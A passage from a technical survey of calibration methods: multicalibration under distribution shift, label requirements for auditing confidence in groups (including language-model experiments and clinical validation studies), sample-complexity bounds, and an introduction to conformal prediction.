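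Kim and colleagues tested the method on two US health surveys. The source survey had 20,050 people, of whom 27.7% died within 15 years, and the target survey had a death rate of 17.6%. The table shows the error in each estimate of the target's death rate.

| Method | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Use the source's death rate | 10.10 |
| Propensity scoring | 2.37 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 1.11 |
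| Random forest, multicalibrated | 0.52 |
| Random forest trained on reweighted data | 0.35 |

The multicalibrated forest beat propensity scoring without using any data from the target during training. It also did well on most demographic groups. One exception was people aged 75 and over, for whom its error was 2.19 points, compared with 0.51 for the ordinary forest.

*Multi-CATE* (2024) extends universal adaptability to estimated treatment effects. *Multicalibration Boosting* shows that multicalibration itself can carry over to a target if the source collection includes every product of a possible density ratio and a group of interest. For example, a predictor that must stay calibrated on medical questions as its users get older needs source groups that combine medicine with age. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the distance between the true density ratio and the nearest one in the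 class.

Wu and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can be almost as accurate as the best possible predictor on every target in a family of covariate shifts. The groups must be rich enough to improve on a constant prediction wherever improvement is possible. For a predictor with ten distinct confidence levels, the theorem guarantees a squared error within 0.03 of the best possible only if the squared calibration error is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. No dataset could confirm an error that small, so the theorem is better evidence that multicalibration and accuracy under covariate shift are connected than that a real predictor has either property.

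### Shifts that the groups do not cover

All these guarantees depend on the chosen groups. Suppose the model in the medicine and law example had been right on 60% of medicine-only and law-only questions, and on 85% of medical law questions and questions in neither field. A confidence of 0.70 for every answer would then be exactly calibrated on medicine, on law and on all questions together. The algorithm would make no patches, and a firm that specialised in medical law would get answers underconfident by 15 points.

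Kim and colleagues saw the effect of a poor choice in an experiment on voter surveys. They created artificial shifts of increasing strength and multicalibrated a predictor with either linear functions or decision trees. The tree version had small errors when a tree had also generated the shift, but considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic curve. The linear version had low error overall.

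Questions absent from the source are a harder problem because w is undefined for them. A new kind of question still falls into some of the existing groups, so its confidence gets corrected, but the patches for those groups come from other questions.

Concept shift breaks the derivation in a different way. If a new statute lowers the model's accuracy on law from 65% to 50%, a predictor that was perfectly calibrated on law becomes overconfident by 15 points, no matter how many groups its developer checked. Wu and colleagues propose handling such changes by defining groups on outcomes as well as inputs. Each group becomes a weight h(x, y), such as the frequency of a question with a given outcome in the target divided by its frequency in the source. The confidence still depends only on the input, and the developer uses the outcome only to check the predictor on labelled data.

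If the collection contains this ratio for every target of interest, and the predictor's squared multicalibration error is at most α, then no adjustment based on confidence alone can lower its expected squared error on any of those targets by more than 2√α. If α = 0, the predictor is calibrated on every target. Wu and colleagues also prove that this property is equivalent to invariance, meaning that the same mapping from the chosen features to a probability is best in every environment.

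A predictor that is calibrated in several environments may have to ignore useful information. Suppose a model's long answers are right 80% of the time and its short ones 60%, but these figures swap in a second environment, and half the answers are long in both. A predictor that uses length can then be calibrated in only one environment. A constant prediction of 0.70 is calibrated in both, but it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If overall accuracy also changed, no predictor based on length would be calibrated in both.

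A multicalibrated predictor always exists when groups depend only on inputs, because η is multicalibrated, but one may not exist when groups depend on outcomes. For example, a predictor calibrated within the group of correct answers must give every correct answer a confidence of 1, which is impossible unless the input determines whether the answer is correct. The developer also has to know something about how outcomes will change, for instance from data collected in several past environments. The proposal therefore works for changes that resemble past ones, and a new statute may bring a different kind of change.

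### Groups based on a model's reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues ran the most detailed test of multicalibration on language models. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before answering, on questions from MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and PopQA. They used a form of P(True) as the raw confidence.

They defined two families of groups, one based on topic and the other on reasoning. For topics, they clustered the questions by meaning, which gave 27 to 42 overlapping groups per benchmark. For reasoning, they wrote ten yes-or-no questions about the text the model produced before its answer, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, treats two answers as plausible, corrects an earlier claim or checks a step independently. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, answered these from the reasoning text, without access to the original question, the correct answer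 or the confidence score.

Overconfidence on some answers within a topic can cancel out underconfidence on others. After multicalibration on topics, the MMLU answers about computer security with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 looked well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning presented several answers as plausible, and 90.6% otherwise. The percentages imply only about 87 answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference of 40 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

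The table shows the Brier score on held-out questions. Histogram binning is the ordinary version, which uses no groups.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
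| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

Ordinary binning accounts for 65% to 86% of the total improvement, depending on the benchmark, but mainly because the raw confidence was so poor. The model answered 83.3% of MMLU correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.833 would have a Brier score of 0.139, almost the same as binning's 0.137. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the raw confidence therefore contained almost no usable information about which answers were correct, and that information came from the groups instead.

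Adding reasoning groups did not improve calibration within topics. Fedorova and colleagues measured the squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each topic and averaged it over topics. Across the four benchmarks, this error ranged from 0.008 to 0.015 with topic groups alone and from 0.010 to 0.014 with reasoning groups added. The lower Brier scores therefore seem to come mainly from better discrimination.

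Reasoning groups reduced error within topics even without topic labels. On PopQA, they lowered the average topic error from 0.041 with ordinary binning to 0.032, compared with 0.009 for topic groups. The worst PopQA topic remained poorly calibrated under every correction. Even after multicalibration on topics, its squared error was 0.090, a typical gap of 30 points. Some of that is probably noise, because a single topic has few held-out answers at each level.

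The gains depend partly on which model labels the reasoning. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B answered the ten questions, adding reasoning groups to topics still lowered the Brier score on all four benchmarks, but by much less on the first three than with Gemma's labels. Another method needed no second model. It grouped answers by the length of the reasoning and by how often it contained phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". Together with topics, these groups lowered the Brier score on MMLU from 0.127 to 0.118, more than half of the gain from Gemma's labels.

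Another test involved predicting which responses human raters had labelled unsafe. Adding the ten reasoning groups to topics barely changed the Brier score, but adding five questions written for that task lowered it from 0.106 to 0.102.

### Twelve transfers between benchmarks

Fedorova and colleagues then fitted each correction on one benchmark and applied it to the other three. The hardest transfers involved PopQA, where the model was right only 21% of the time. When fitted on MMLU, histogram binning raised the Brier score on PopQA from 0.382 to 0.464, while reasoning groups lowered it to 0.245.

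The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so the next table shows only calibration error, measured as the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within topics of the target benchmark.

| Fitted on | Tested on | None | Binning | Topics | Reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.106 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.106 | 0.074 | 0.066 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
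| PopQA | MMLU | 0.106 | 0.322 | 0.316 | 0.131 | 0.158 |
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.216 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.216 | 0.106 | 0.098 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| PopQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.312 | 0.188 | 0.198 |
| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.115 | 0.066 | 0.094 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.115 | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.115 | 0.127 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
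| MMLU | PopQA | 0.274 | 0.353 | 0.365 | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| MMLU-Pro | PopQA | 0.274 | 0.323 | 0.259 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.274 | 0.134 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.074 |

Binning made calibration worse than no correction in five of the twelve transfers, correction by topic group did so in three, and correction by reasoning group did so in one. The counts are the same for the Brier score. In the transfer from PopQA to MMLU, every correction made both calibration and the Brier score worse. The model is right 21% of the time on PopQA and 83% of the time on MMLU, so a correction learned on PopQA makes it underconfident on MMLU.

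Part of the improvement on PopQA is better calibration, but the confidence is still not usable. Reasoning groups fitted on MMLU and applied to PopQA reduced the typical gap from about 52 points to 38. Fitting the same groups on PopQA itself would have reduced it to 18.

Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics transfer less well because topic clusters from one benchmark may not describe the questions in another, while the questions about reasoning keep their meaning. This seems right, since PopQA's obscure people and places have no close counterpart among MMLU's exam subjects, but a model can express uncertainty about either. But the results don't test the theorems on covariate shift, because MMLU has lettered options and PopQA requires a short written answer, so the source contains nothing like the target's inputs. A sign of uncertainty can also mean something different on each benchmark,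 since a guess among four options is right more often than a guess at a name.

Adding topics to the reasoning groups gave the lowest Brier score on all four original benchmarks but worsened the score in eleven of the twelve transfers. A developer who chose groups by their performance on the calibration benchmark would pick the wrong ones for a product with different questions.

### Who chooses the groups

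A group can be included in the collection for two reasons, which Fedorova and colleagues call external and internal importance. Medicine is externally important to a hospital, which needs calibrated confidence on medical questions whether or not the topic predicts errors. Answers whose reasoning contains a guess don't need a separate guarantee, but they form an internally important group if checking them reveals errors that don't show up in the other groups.

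Developers can find the second kind by experiment. The first kind depends on which mistakes are harmful, and the people who rely on the answers usually know that better than the developer does. In the experiments above, a clustering program drew the topic groups without anyone deciding which subjects mattered. The topic-level results cover only groups with at least 1% of the calibration sample, which excluded three of PopQA's 37 topics. A model's original training rewards accurate confidence least on rare topics.

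One response is to include every group that a simple rule can describe, instead of choosing among them. The number of groups then grows quickly. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, combinations of four give about 3.7 million groups. The running time of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm grows in proportion to this number. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that any algorithm's running time must grow as some power of the number of groups unless the groups or the outcomes have helpful structure. The number of labels required is also a limit, and it grows roughly as 1/ε³ for a calibration error of ε, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026).

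The groups must also be identifiable from the recorded data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that if the only recorded attribute is membership of a community, no algorithm can identify its qualified members, and multicalibration gives them no protection. Similarly, a hospital cannot ask for a language model to be calibrated on questions from junior doctors unless the system records who is asking.

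### Whether ordinary training is enough

Every patch lowers the Brier score, so a predictor that no patch can improve is already multicalibrated. A large enough neural network could represent the patched versions of itself, so training it to minimise the Brier score might make patching unnecessary. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument in theory. Multicalibrating after training also leaves fewer labelled examples to train on, because some are set aside for patching.

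*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) considers whether setting data aside for patching is worthwhile. It cites experiments in which ordinary calibration methods, such as isotonic regression, left a smaller multicalibration error than patching did on some benchmark tasks. However, the simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* include random forests that were more accurate overall than a linear model but had larger errors within groups.

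Whether patching helps a language model probably depends on where the confidence comes from. The theory applies to a predictor trained on labelled outcomes to minimise the Brier score or a similar loss. Qwen3-8B was not trained to minimise the error of its P(True) score, and using topic groups gave that score a lower average topic error than ordinary binning did on all four benchmarks. The reduction was small on MMLU, from 0.011 to 0.008, and large on PopQA, from 0.041 to 0.009. A classifier trained on graded answers, with the topic and the reasoning among its inputs, might get much of the same benefit without patching, but Fedorova and colleagues did not test one. Their tests, like those of Kim and colleagues, used existing datasets, so they don't show how well multicalibration works in a deployed system whose questions keep changing.

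## How many labelled examples calibration in each group needs

Developers need labelled examples both to audit a predictor and to learn one. Auditing means measuring how well a fixed predictor is calibrated in each group. It is an ordinary sampling problem, and the number of labels it needs is easy to calculate. Learning means producing a multicalibrated predictor, for example with the patching algorithm. Theorists know how fast the number of labels needed for learning grows as the permitted error shrinks, but not how many a particular developer should collect.

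Patching a predictor and checking its calibration also require separate examples, because a predictor usually looks better calibrated on the data used to patch it than on new data.

### Auditing one group

Take n labelled answers from one group, all with about the same confidence, and let p be the model's true accuracy on such answers. The share of correct answers in the sample varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of samples it lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p. To estimate the accuracy to within a margin d, the auditor therefore needs

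n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 385 labels if the accuracy is 0.5, which is the worst case, and about 138 if it is 0.9. A margin of 1 point takes 25 times as many. The 95% describes the sampling procedure, not the model's own confidence.

Checking ten confidence bins takes up to 3,850 labels for the group. If the group makes up 1% of traffic and the auditor labels answers at random from all traffic, the total rises to 385,000. Sampling only within the group brings it back to 3,850, but the system must be able to recognise the group's questions before anyone grades them. The sample must also be random within the group, since questions from a law textbook, for example, may be harder or easier than those a law firm's clients ask.

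Even 3,850 assumes that the auditor can fill every bin evenly. If only 2% of the group's answers fall in some bin, the auditor needs a random sample of 19,250 answers to get 385 in that bin. But the auditor can see the model's confidence before anyone grades the answers, and so can choose answers from the emptier bins. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) analyses this kind of selection and tests it on MMLU. With 2,000 labels, the estimated calibration error was off by less than 0.01 for each of three models.

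Another model's grades cannot fully replace the labels. Wang points out that a calibrated model and a badly miscalibrated one can give the same answers to the same questions with the same confidence scores, and differ only in which answers are correct. This is a worst case, and a judge model that is strong in the subject may grade most answers correctly, but the auditor still needs some trustworthy labels to check this.

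### Checking many groups

An auditor who checks 100 groups in ten bins each computes 1,000 intervals. If each has a 5% chance of missing the true accuracy, about 50 will miss it. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of checks. This raises the multiplier in the formula from 1.96 to about 4.06, and the number of labels one bin needs in the worst case from 385 to about 1,650. Making 1,000 checks instead of one therefore takes just over four times as many labels per bin. The total is still about 1.65 million labels if the groups don't overlap. Overlapping groups need fewer, because one labelled answer on medical law counts towards both medicine and law.

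The formula also leaves out power, the chance of detecting a real problem. If a bin is truly off by 5 points, an audit with 385 labels will detect this only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 785 labels. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends that subgroup audits report their power and correct for the number of groups. It examines where clinical models disagree with each other rather than calibration, but the statistical difficulty is the same. Its results were clearest for a broad group of patients with cardiac diagnoses and much less certain for smaller combinations.

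Estimates of the total number of labels needed can depend heavily on how the auditor is assumed to sample. Wang calculates that an audit of ten groups, the smallest with 5% of cases, needs 1.25 million labels to measure calibration to within 2 points for a model with a 5% error rate. About 700,000 are available for medical imaging. But this calculation multiplies by the number of groups, which is unnecessary because a single random sample can serve all of them. Without that factor, the same formula gives 125,000 labels, and sampling the same number of cases from each group would reduce this to 62,500.

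### When errors are rare

The formula for n is unreliable when a sample contains few errors. If all 30 answers in a sample are correct, the estimated standard deviation is zero, which would suggest that the model never makes mistakes. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, avoids this problem. It is the highest error rate at which a sample with so few errors would occur at least 5% of the time.

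With no errors, the calculation is short. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n answers are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 29 the bound is just under 10%, so 29 answers without an error support the statement "at most 10% errors" at 95% confidence. A limit of 1% takes 299. Each error found raises the requirement:

| Errors found | Answers needed for a 10% limit | For a 5% limit | For a 1% limit |
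|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The auditor must fix the number of answers in advance. Someone who keeps adding answers until the result looks good will eventually certify some models that exceed the limit.

Testing on the smallest samples also rejects most good models. A model with a true error rate of 5% meets a 10% limit, but it has only a 23% chance of answering 29 questions without an error. A larger sample allows some errors. With 200 answers, the 10% limit allows up to 12 errors, or 6%, which is why a model that was wrong 8.1% of the time could not be certified with Shen's 200-question calibration sets.

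Miscalibration is harder to detect in more accurate models because they make fewer errors. If a model errs once in 1,000 answers, a sample of a few hundred will usually contain no errors, and would probably contain none even if the model erred twice as often. Wang proves that no method can detect miscalibration comparable in size to the error rate until the sample is large enough that about one error is expected.

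### Why small groups look miscalibrated

Auditors often report one ECE figure per group instead of an interval for each bin. In small samples this figure is too high on average. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in each bin differs from the confidence by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each difference, so chance differences above and below zero add up instead of cancelling. In a bin with n answers and true accuracy p, the expected gap is about

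0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated both overall and within a small group. It answers 10,000 questions, 100 of them from the group, with accuracy near 80% throughout. With ten bins holding equal numbers of questions, the expected ECE is about 0.01 over all questions and about 0.10 in the group. An auditor who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the model was ten times worse calibrated on the group.

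Kumar and colleagues note that the overestimate of calibration error can also differ between models, which could change how the models rank. They propose estimating this bias and subtracting it. In their simulations, the corrected figure was closer to the true calibration error, especially with many bins or few examples, though they describe the correction for ECE as a heuristic.

Wide bins make the measured expected calibration error (ECE) too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) analyses this binning bias separately from the bias caused by a finite sample. Using more bins reduces the binning bias but increases the finite-sample bias. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measures the net bias by simulating data with a known calibration curve and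 comparing the average measured ECE with the true error.

Wang proves a limit on how precisely any method can estimate ECE from randomly chosen examples, so better estimators cannot remove the problem entirely. If the unknown constants are set to 1 and the model gets 15% of the questions wrong, the limit is an error of roughly 0.022 for the full MMLU benchmark of 14,042 questions and 0.084 for a single subject with 250. A difference of a few points between two models' ECE on one subject could therefore be estimation error.

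### Measuring multicalibration without bins

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, measure calibration without bins. They sort a group's answers from lowest to highest confidence, keep a running total of outcome minus confidence, and divide it by the number of answers. The Kuiper metric is the difference between the highest and lowest values of this total, including its starting value of zero. It equals the largest net miscalibration over any range of confidence, so the auditor doesn't have to choose the ranges in advance.

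For the invented model from the start, which gave 100 answers at three confidence levels, the running total is −0.02 after the answers at 0.55, −0.035 after those at 0.75, and −0.11 after those at 0.95. The Kuiper metric, measured at these three points, is 0.11. This equals the ECE because the model is overconfident at every level.

The metric also has a simple noise level. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the running total is a random walk whose final value has standard deviation

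σ = √(Σ c(1 − c)) / n

where c is the confidence of each answer. The expected Kuiper metric is then at most about 1.6σ. For the 100 answers σ is 0.036, so chance alone would produce a value of up to about 0.06 on average. The observed 0.11 is nearly twice that.

To summarise many groups, Guy and colleagues divide each group's metric by its own σ, multiply by the σ of the whole population, and report the largest result. They tested this on predictions of whether California households owned a tablet computer. They kept a quarter of the 134,094 surveyed households for testing and generated up to 1,000 groups at random, some with as few as ten households.

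| Measure | Before isotonic regression | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kuiper metric, all households | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Largest group value, weighted by noise | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Largest group value, unweighted | 0.407 | 0.535 |

Isotonic regression improved calibration by the first two measures, but the unweighted maximum got worse. That maximum came from very small groups, where even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected measured error of about 0.2. The largest of 1,000 noisy figures will usually be well above their average.

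However, weighting by noise can let a mild problem in the population hide a serious one in a small group, as Guy and colleagues acknowledge. The σ of a group with 1% of the population is typically about ten times that of the whole, so the group's metric counts for a tenth as much. A hospital that depends on one small group should look at that group's own metric and noise level.

### Sample sizes in medicine

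Medical statisticians have worked on the auditing problem for longer, because hospitals use models that predict risks such as death or deterioration. They call an audit on new patients external validation, and they count events, which are patients who had the predicted outcome. For a language model, the rarer outcome is usually a wrong answer.

Early advice consisted of rules of thumb. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more, based on tests of six published models on samples drawn repeatedly from a large dataset. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) reports a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. A language model with 95% accuracy would have to answer about 4,000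 questions to produce 200 errors, close to the 3,850 labels calculated above for ten bins.

For smaller datasets, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to estimate only the calibration intercept and slope, which are the b and a of the Platt scaling formula. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Estimating these takes fewer patients than estimating a full calibration curve, but a model can have a good intercept and slope and still be miscalibrated at some predicted probabilities.

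Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue against fixed rules for sample size, because the required sample also depends on how a model's predictions are distributed. In their method, the researcher chooses how precisely to estimate each measure of performance, calculates the sample size needed for each, and uses the largest. They apply it to a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted to hospital with covid-19. Estimating the ratio of observed to expected events requires 423 patients, and estimating discrimination requires 347. Estimating the calibration slope requires 949 patients for a 95% interval 0.3 wide, or 2,137 for one 0.2 wide.

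They then simulated 100 validation studies of each size, assuming a perfectly calibrated model, and looked at how far apart the resulting calibration curves were.

| Patients | Events | Typical spread of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

With only 100 patients, a predicted risk of 90% could correspond to an observed risk from about 60% to 100%. Riley and colleagues consider 949 patients a sensible target, because a much larger study would narrow the range only slightly more than 949 patients would.

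These samples are smaller than 3,850 mainly because the calculation is for estimating the slope of one smooth curve, while the bin method estimates ten accuracies separately. This saves labels if the true curve is smooth, but it may not be for a language model, whose confidence scores often cluster at a few values.

A newer version of the method allows for uncertainty about the inputs. In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) plan a study of the same covid-19 model. With slightly different inputs, the original method gives a sample size of 1,056 patients, and a 90% chance of achieving the desired precision requires 1,181. Without the requirement on the calibration slope, 522 would be enough. The larger study would raise the expected gain in net benefit by only 8.8%, where net benefit weighs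 correct treatments against unnecessary ones. An audit may therefore need far fewer labels than a full check of calibration if its only purpose is to decide whether to use a model at one fixed threshold. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that researchers can run the same calculations within subgroups, in which case each subgroup needs its own sample.

### Learning a multicalibrated predictor

To learn a multicalibrated predictor, the developer has to find suitable confidence scores for every kind of question that the groups can tell apart. Theoretical work usually measures the result by the error in each group g,

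error(g) = Σ |E[g(X) · 1{f(X) = v} · (v − Y)]|, summed over all values v of the confidence

where 1{f(X) = v} is 1 for questions with confidence v and 0 for others. For the group of all questions, this is ECE. The multicalibration error is the largest error over the groups, and the developer wants it to be at most ε.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that about 1/ε³ labels are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration when the number of groups may grow as a fixed power of 1/ε. Overall calibration takes only about 1/ε², as does multicalibration on a fixed set of groups. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1,000 in the first case and by about 100 in the other two.

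Overall calibration needs few labelled examples because a developer can estimate the model's accuracy and use it as the confidence for every answer. A similar method works for a fixed set of groups. Three groups divide the questions into at most eight cells, according to which groups each question belongs to, and the developer can estimate the accuracy in each cell and use it as the confidence for answers there. This takes few examples only when there are few groups or most combinations are empty, because each added group can double the number of cells. Ten groups can produce 1,024 cells, and twenty can produce more than a million.

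With many groups, the best known method processes the labelled examples one at a time and adjusts its confidence scores as it goes. If it uses K confidence levels and T examples, rounding to the nearest level adds an error of about 1/K, and chance variation adds about √(K/T). The two balance when K is about T^(1/3). The error is then about 1/T^(1/3), so reducing it to ε takes about 1/ε³ examples. This bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so squaring the number of groups doubles it.

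### Why fewer labels are not enough

To prove that no method can do better in general, the paper constructs a difficult case in four steps.

1. There are m kinds of question, with m close to 1/ε. Accuracy rises from one kind to the next like a staircase, and small shifts of about 1/m in the steps encode a hidden message.
2. A small collection of groups can approximately separate the first i kinds of question from the rest, for every i. Because accuracy only rises, positive and negative errors at any given confidence lie on opposite sides of such a split, so they cannot cancel unnoticed. A predictor with low multicalibration error must therefore be close to the true accuracy on most kinds of question.
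3. Such a predictor is precise enough to reveal the hidden message.
4. The message contains about m bits, and each labelled example provides at most about 1/m² bits of information about it. Reading the message takes about m × m² = m³ examples, or 1/ε³.

The number of groups in this construction grows only as a power of log(1/ε), so the high cost does not require an enormous collection.

Earlier work left a wide range for the number of labelled examples needed. The table converts the main results to the error measure above and omits logarithmic factors. A randomised predictor draws its confidence for each question from a distribution, so it can give the same question different confidence scores.

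| Result | Type of predictor | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | Deterministic | At most 1/ε⁷ |
| Boosting algorithm of 2023 | Deterministic | At most 1/ε¹⁰ |
| Online and game-theoretic algorithms of 2022 and 2023 | Randomised | At most 1/ε⁴ |
| Online algorithm of 2025, adapted | Randomised | At most 1/ε³ |
| Lower bound of 2025 | Deterministic | At least 1/ε^2.5 |
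| Lower bound of April 2026 | Either | At least 1/ε³ |

Several of these algorithms had guarantees for a different error measure, so converting those guarantees may account for some of the extra examples they need. It is still unknown whether a deterministic predictor can match 1/ε³.

*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, August 2026) extended the result to systems that predict several linked quantities. A hospital might want a patient's expected length of stay, its variance and its skewness, which measures how lopsided the possible outcomes are. Each quantity has a meaning only relative to the ones before it. For k ≥ 2 such quantities, the required number of labels grows as 1/ε^(k+2), or 1/ε⁵ in the hospital example. The proof again uses a hidden message, but now in a grid with m^k kinds of case, so reading it takes about m^k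 × m² examples.

Conditions weaker than full multicalibration need fewer labels. In *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) note that multiaccuracy, which compares only average confidence with accuracy in each group, needs about 1/α² labels for an error of α. They propose conditions between multiaccuracy and full multicalibration. The weakest of these also requires the model's errors in each group to be uncorrelated with its confidence, which prevents confidence from varying more within a group than the true probabilities do. The reduction in labels is greatest when a model must give calibrated probabilities for every option of a multiple-choice question. With four options, their bound on the number of labels grows as 1/α²⁰ for full multicalibration and as 1/α⁴ for the intermediate conditions.

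### What the rates hide

The 1/ε³ figure omits constant factors and logarithms, which can be large, and it describes the hardest case, so it doesn't give the number of labels to collect. Real groups and accuracies may need far fewer labels than the hardest case.

More importantly, the definition of error understates miscalibration in small groups. g(X) is zero for every question outside the group, so the error is the average gap within the group multiplied by the group's share of all questions. If a group makes up 1% of the data, its error cannot exceed 0.01, so even a predictor that gives full confidence to wrong answers throughout the group satisfies ε = 0.01.

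Limiting the average gap in that group to 5 points requires ε = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which makes 1/ε³ 8 billion and 1/ε² 4 million. Even 4 million is far more than simple cases need. A random sample of 40,000 answers contains about 400 from the group, enough to estimate the group's accuracy to within 5 points and use that as the confidence for all its answers. The general rate doesn't account for a small group contributing little noise to the total as well as little error.

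Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original definition measures errors relative to each group's size. This protects small groups, but the number of labels then depends on the size of the smallest one. A developer can also oversample a small group. If that group supplies half of the training examples, a gap of 5 points corresponds to ε = 0.025, and 1/ε³ falls from 8 billion to 64,000. The training data then have a different mix from the questions in use, so the developer must either reweight the examples or ensure that the groups together cover every question without overlapping.

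## Conformal prediction and its guarantee under shift

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. This guarantee doesn't require estimating accuracy at each confidence level, so a developer needs only 99 graded answers, which are too few to estimate accuracy at even one level to within 5 percentage points.

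### How split conformal prediction works

In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the calibration examples are separate from the data that trained the model. The developer then takes four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when y looks like a bad answer to question x. For multiple-choice questions, a common score is one minus the probability the model gives to option y.
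2. Compute the score of the correct answer to each of the n calibration questions.
3. Choose a target coverage 1 − α, and let q be the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at most q.

With 99 examples and a 90% target, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. With eight examples, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the set has to include every possible answer.

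The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, the score of the new question's correct answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. It is at most q exactly when it ranks among the lowest 90, which happens with probability 90/100. For other sample sizes, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), and ties can only raise it.

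This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a poor model still gets the target coverage, but its prediction sets are large. The method is easiest to apply when the possible answers form a short list. For open-ended questions, the developer first has to generate candidates, and the right answer may not be among them.

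### Coverage and calibration

Coverage is a property of sets, while calibration concerns the probability attached to a single answer. Suppose half of a system's sets contain one answer, which is right 80% of the time, and the other half contain every option. Coverage is then 90%, the guaranteed level. But a user who gave each single answer a 90% chance of being right would be overconfident by 10 percentage points.

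Conformal prediction also cannot show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated, because it uses only the order of the scores. Replacing every probability p with p², without rescaling, would change the calibration but leave every prediction set the same.

### What the average leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over both calibration samples and questions. A developer has only one calibration sample, and its threshold may be too low. If the examples are independent and have no ties, a threshold's coverage follows a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 99 examples, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, and coverage has a 6% chance of being below 85%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is just under 1 point.

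A slightly higher threshold deals with this. If the developer uses the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th, coverage will be at least 90% for more than 95% of calibration samples. This stronger guarantee requires the examples to be independent, not just exchangeable.

The average over questions is harder to fix. Suppose 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the calibration data give a threshold of 0.70. The table shows coverage at this threshold and a higher one, for the original mix and for a deployment where 80% of the questions are hard.

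| Threshold | Easy questions | Hard questions | Original mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 97% | 62% | 90% | 69% |
| 0.85 | 98% | 88% | 96% | 90% |

At 0.70, the guarantee holds for the original mix, but more than a third of the sets for hard questions miss the right answer. When hard questions become more common, overall coverage drops to 69%, even though the model is just as good at each kind of question as before, as in the algebra and law example.

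### Why no method can cover every question

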